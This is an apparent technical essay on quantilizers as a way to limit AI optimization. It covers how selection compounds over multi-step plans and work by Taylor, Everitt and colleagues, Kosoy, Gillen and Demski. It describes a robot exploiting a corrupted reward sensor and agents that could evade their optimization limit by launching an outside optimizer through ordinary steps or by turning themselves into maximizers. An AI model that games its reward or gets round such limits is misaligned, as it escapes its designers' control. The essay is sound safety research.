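In a simple hypothetical case, a walker stands on a clifftop with the edge 20 paces to the right. The base distribution moves the walker one pace left or right with equal probability, and the score rises towards the right. Over 20 paces, the base distribution takes the walker over the edge about once in a million walks. A quantilizer that keeps the better half of the options at every pace always moves right, so the walker always falls. Someone checking each pace against the base distribution would find nothing odd, because it moves right half the time.

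If the whole plan is to stay at q = 0.01, each of the 20 steps can be optimized only to about q = 0.79, the twentieth root of 0.01. The walker then goes right 63% of the time and falls about once in 10,000 walks, which is 100 times the rate under the base distribution.

| Steps | Largest density ratio with q = 0.5 at each step | q allowed at each step for q = 0.01 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.40 |
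| 20 | 1 million | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 0.995 |

In a plan of 1,000 steps, the quantilizer can discard only the worst 0.5% of options at each step, so it barely differs from sampling directly from the base distribution.

The fractions can differ between steps. The bound holds as long as they multiply to at least 0.01 along every possible path, so an agent could track the running product, use a small fraction at one important decision and sample directly from the base distribution at every other step. This would be a stricter version of the budget that Cohen and colleagues gave their teacher agents, which limited the average log ratio over a whole conversation.

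Selecting step by step also yields a lower average score for the same bound on the density ratio. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each step earns an independent score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Plans drawn from the base distribution average a total of 10. Keeping the top 79% at each step raises the average to 12.1, while keeping the top 1% of complete plans raises it to about 13.4. Both rules have a maximum density ratio of roughly 100. The stepwise rule scores lower because it rejects plans with one poor step even when the other 19 are excellent.

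### When the costs of different steps don't interact

Taylor identified an important exception. Suppose the steps are separate tasks, so that earlier choices don't affect later ones, and the total cost is just the sum of a cost for each step:

$$c(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a_t).$$

The original bound applies to each term, so

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_t E_Q[c_t] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_t E_\gamma[c_t] = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c].$$

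If the harm from a combination of choices is at most the sum of the harms from each choice, quantilizing twenty tasks at q = 0.5 at most doubles the total expected harm. This holds even though some combinations become about a million times more likely.

A small example of Taylor's shows what happens when the combination does matter. An agent twice names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that many points each time. The base picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is one eighth. Quantilizing each choice separately gives two numbers above 0.875, for an average total of 1.875. Quantilizing over pairs gives a random pair that adds up to at least 1.5, for an average total of about 1.67. If a pair is harmful exactly when both numbers are above 0.875, the base causes harm one time in 64, quantilizing over pairs causes it one time in eight, and quantilizing each choice separately causes it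 every time.

Taylor also gives a more alarming case. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base does either with equal probability. Unknown to the designers, another computer writes a 1 to a file for each sale and a 0 for each purchase, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. The file could contain the code of a dangerous AI. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the base, so anyone who assumed that costs add up would conclude that the agent is at most twice as costly as random trading. Taylor doesn't think that independent quantilizing would produce such a file, but the example shows that people who assumed additive costs would accept an agent that produced one.

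If the tasks are separate and every harm results from a combination of at most two choices, only the density ratio for pairs of choices matters, so expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q². If a harm can involve up to five choices, the limit is 1/q⁵. At q = 0.5, these factors are 4 and 32, however many tasks there are. A designer who knew the maximum number of choices involved in any harm could therefore calculate a bound without knowing what the harms are.

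The steps of a single plan are rarely separate tasks, though. In the clifftop example, all the harm comes from the last step, so the total harm is still, in a sense, the sum of the harm at each step. But that step is harmful only at the edge, which the base distribution almost never reaches. Human behaviour does little harm on average across the situations people get themselves into, but a long run of slightly better-than-usual choices can lead to a situation with no record of human behaviour.

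### Quantilizing over situations

One response is to apply the limit to the situations an agent ends up in instead of the actions that take it there. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent in a world with a finite number of possible situations, called *states*. In most states the agent observes the true reward, but in a few corrupt ones the observed reward may be completely wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

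In the simplest version, the agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at least 10% of states have a reward of 0.9 or more, at least 5% have 0.95 or more, and so on. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968. At least 3.2% of states reach it, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most 0.1/3.2, or about 3%. The agent's average true reward is at most 0.06 below the best possible. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly everything.

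Sampling from high-scoring *policies* (complete rules for how to act) wouldn't give this protection. If there are many ways to enter and leave one corrupt state, nearly all the top policies may collect their reward there, and choosing among them at random only varies the route. A planner's proposals could easily have the same problem, since they might differ in hundreds of details but all score highly because of one scoring mistake.

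Randomizing over actions has a similar weakness. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 999 lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. A rule that mostly picks actions at random reaches the corrupt state almost every time, while a quantilizer over the two states picks the good one half the time.

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. They compared the simple agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns which actions lead to the most reward, and ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

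| Goal tiles | True reward, Q-learning | True reward, quantilizer at three thresholds | Average if it picked evenly among the goal and corrupt tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer did far better with two or four goal tiles, but its results varied a lot from run to run because a run that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing.

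Few real tasks let an agent earn reward by staying put. For the general case, Everitt and colleagues define a quantilizer that chooses among policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states. It picks a state at random from all these sets and follows the policy whose set contains it, so a policy that earns reward in many states is more likely to be chosen than one that depends on a single state. The bound is weak when the agent has to travel between rewarding states. If travel takes half its time, the bound can guarantee at most half the maximum reward. The definition is also purely theoretical, because the agent has to evaluate every policy. Even the 25-tile grid has about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies that assign one of five moves to each tile.

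Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal control* (2018) has a trusted base and a practical algorithm. It covers finite *Markov decision processes*, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The hidden cost is an unknown penalty attached to each state, and the designers know only that its average under the trusted policy is at most k. Let d(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let d_γ(s) be the same share for the trusted policy. The agent's guaranteed performance is then

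$$E_d[U] - k\,\max_s \frac{d(s)}{d_\gamma(s)},$$

and the *quantilal policy* is the one that makes this as high as possible. For a single choice, the ordinary quantilizer's guarantee was E_Q[U] − k/q. Here the largest ratio between times spent in a state replaces 1/q. The walker who always goes right is at the edge about a million times as often as the trusted walker, so the formula counts the danger that a check on each pace misses.

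Kosoy proves that the best policy needs no memory of the past, as long as the weight given to later times shrinks at a constant rate. The policy generally has to randomize, unlike an ordinary optimal policy. The first version of the algorithm could approximate the best policy as closely as desired in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, finds the policy exactly by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints make these shares consistent with how the world moves from state to state, rule out states the trusted policy never visits, and hold the guarantee below its value for the worst penalty. With 1,000 states and ten actions, there are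 10,001 unknowns, a modest size for such a program.

This is probably the best technical answer to the problem of many steps, but it depends on what counts as a state. If the state records only the current task, Kosoy's limit matches Taylor's exception, and choices in different tasks don't multiply. If the state records everything the agent has done, the limit is as strict as quantilizing over whole plans. Recording more protects against more kinds of harm, but 20 yes-or-no choices produce about two million possible histories, and the trading program's file would need a state for every sequence of a million trades. The algorithm is fast only when the state can leave out most of the past, which is safe only if no hidden cost depends on what is left out. Kosoy also assumes that the designers know how the world responds to each action, and leaves unknown, partly observed and continuous worlds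 to future work.

### Fixing the distribution over whole plans first

Gillen proposes a planner that chooses one step at a time without compounding the selection across steps. It samples the first step from the distribution of a quantilizer over whole plans, then the second step from the same distribution given the first, and so on. The finished plan is an exact sample from the whole-plan quantilizer, so its density ratio is at most 1/q however many steps it has.

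Taylor's quantilizer over pairs has q = 1/8, so each pair it keeps should become eight times as likely.

| First number | Times likelier than under the base | Allowed range for the second | Times likelier than under the base | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 to 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 to 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 2.5 | 8 |

The lower the first number, the harder the selection on the second. The planner has to know how promising each first step is. After a first number of 0.9, the base reaches a total of 1.5 with probability 40%, compared with 12.5% overall, which gives the factor of 3.2.

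For a real plan, someone has to estimate that chance for every option at every step. If the base goes on to finish a top-1% plan once in 100 tries, estimating the chance to within roughly 10% takes about 10,000 sample continuations. Errors multiply across steps, just as selection does. If each step can be 10% too likely, a plan of 20 steps can be 6.7 times too likely, and a plan of 1,000 steps can be 10⁴¹ times too likely. Random errors would largely cancel out, but a worst-case guarantee has to hold even when they don't.

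A commenter objected to Gillen that policies made of individually likely actions may be unlikely as a whole. Splitting plans into parts exactly would avoid this, but the commenter suspected that exact factorizations are rare. One can always write a plan's probability as a product of conditional probabilities, but it is rare to find a split whose parts a planner can handle without considering the whole plan at each step.

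Gillen agreed that the final distribution might be hard to factorize but expected that the base would be easy to factorize approximately in many ways. He hoped to prove that some of these approximations change q only slightly or not at all, though he had not yet worked on this. If that failed, he suggested correcting the approximate planner with rejection sampling, since the right probability of any acceptable plan is easy to calculate by dividing its base probability by q.

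The correction works for short plans. With errors of up to 10% per step in either direction, the filter would accept at least one draft in seven for plans of 20 steps, but for 1,000 steps it might accept only one in 10⁴¹. The right probability is also easy to calculate only if the base can supply a reliable figure for the whole plan, and it is doubtful that an imitator could do this for a novel plan. So Gillen's reply gives a way to check a planner that is already nearly right, but it doesn't yet show how to build one for long plans.

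### Searches inside a search

Gillen's planner could work in any order that makes sampling easy, perhaps by reasoning backwards from the goal to some intermediate states and then quantilizing towards each. These smaller searches also count towards the limit on optimization. If a planner assembles a plan from 20 parts and takes the best of eight drafts for each part, the finished plan can be 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times likelier than under the base distribution. Quantilizing over finished plans with q = 0.1 multiplies that by at most ten, yet q = 0.1 may be the only figure the designers report.

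A subroutine that maximizes, like the one that set the shop's prices, is worse still. If people would choose its price list one time in a billion and the subroutine always returns it, this one step has a density ratio of a billion. *Mild optimization* proposes that the power of any optimizer an agent creates, internally or in the world, should count against the agent's own limit. This is easy to calculate for searches that the designers wrote themselves, since taking the best of eight candidates is three bits of optimization. But a trained network may have learned to do something like a search internally, with no list of candidates to count.

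A plan can also launch an optimizer in the outside world. Limiting the agent's effort instead of its score wouldn't help much, because building a second AI to do the work may take the least effort. Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer with a base distribution of human actions rarely builds one, because people rarely do.

The protection is stronger if the quantilizer's limit applies to outcomes as well as plans. Suppose a maximizer would reliably cause an outcome that otherwise happens once in a billion times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may then cause that outcome at most once in ten million times, by any means. It therefore can't routinely launch the maximizer, even if launching it looks like an ordinary action. Enforcing this limit requires predicting what a new optimizer will do, which may be very hard.

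Neither limiting each step nor limiting the whole plan helps if the base is a planner that often launches optimizers. But even with a human base, an agent that quantilizes each step separately could launch an optimizer through a series of ordinary steps. Suppose launching one takes four steps, such as renting servers and downloading code, and people take each step one time in 1,000, independently of the others. People complete all four once in a trillion times. A quantilizer over whole plans with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten billion times. An agent that quantilizes each step at q = 0.01 can make each one up to 100 times as likely, so it could complete all four once in 10,000 times.

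Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximizer as its successor or turn itself into one. His best guess at a remedy is to penalize policies that gain much more power, measured by attainable utility, than the quantilizer should need. A commenter replied that quantilizing agents can be stable under self-modification, and pointed to then-unpublished work.

### Quantilizing the search for a safe base

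In 2018, Abram Demski considered what to do if nobody knows which base distribution is safe. The agent could learn one from human feedback, but learning is itself a search, which might find a distribution that only looks safe. So Demski proposed quantilizing that search too. This requires a safe distribution over base distributions, which the agent would also have to learn, and so on at each higher level. To keep the levels manageable, the agent would learn a single notion of a "non-fishy" way of doing things and apply it at every level. It would start with very broad assumptions, optimize very little, and ask people questions by default.

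This *recursive quantilization* would limit searches that an ordinary quantilizer leaves unlimited, but the factors multiply across levels as they do across steps. If the agent picks a base from the top tenth of candidate bases and then a plan from the top tenth of that base, the plan is at most 100 times likelier than if both choices had been random. A third such level raises the limit to 1,000. With endlessly many levels, the total factor stays finite only if the selection shrinks fast enough from one level to the next. For example, one bit of selection at the first level, half a bit at the second, a quarter at the third and so on add up to two bits, or a factor of four. Expected harm is then at most four times the average harm under the distribution the series starts from, so the guarantee still depends on trusting that distribution.

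Demski called the idea fairly hopeless and worried most about the feedback people would have to give. People can sometimes judge a plan, but to judge a distribution over plans, they would have to look at typical and unusual examples, make sure these were representative, and check that the code producing them wasn't pursuing some goal of its own. At the next level, they would be judging distributions over distributions. Demski thought this would take a massive advance in tools for understanding such systems.

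The follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, adds that the 2018 design did not provide *whole-process feedback*, the ability of people to correct every part of the system that can adapt, including the part that handles their corrections.
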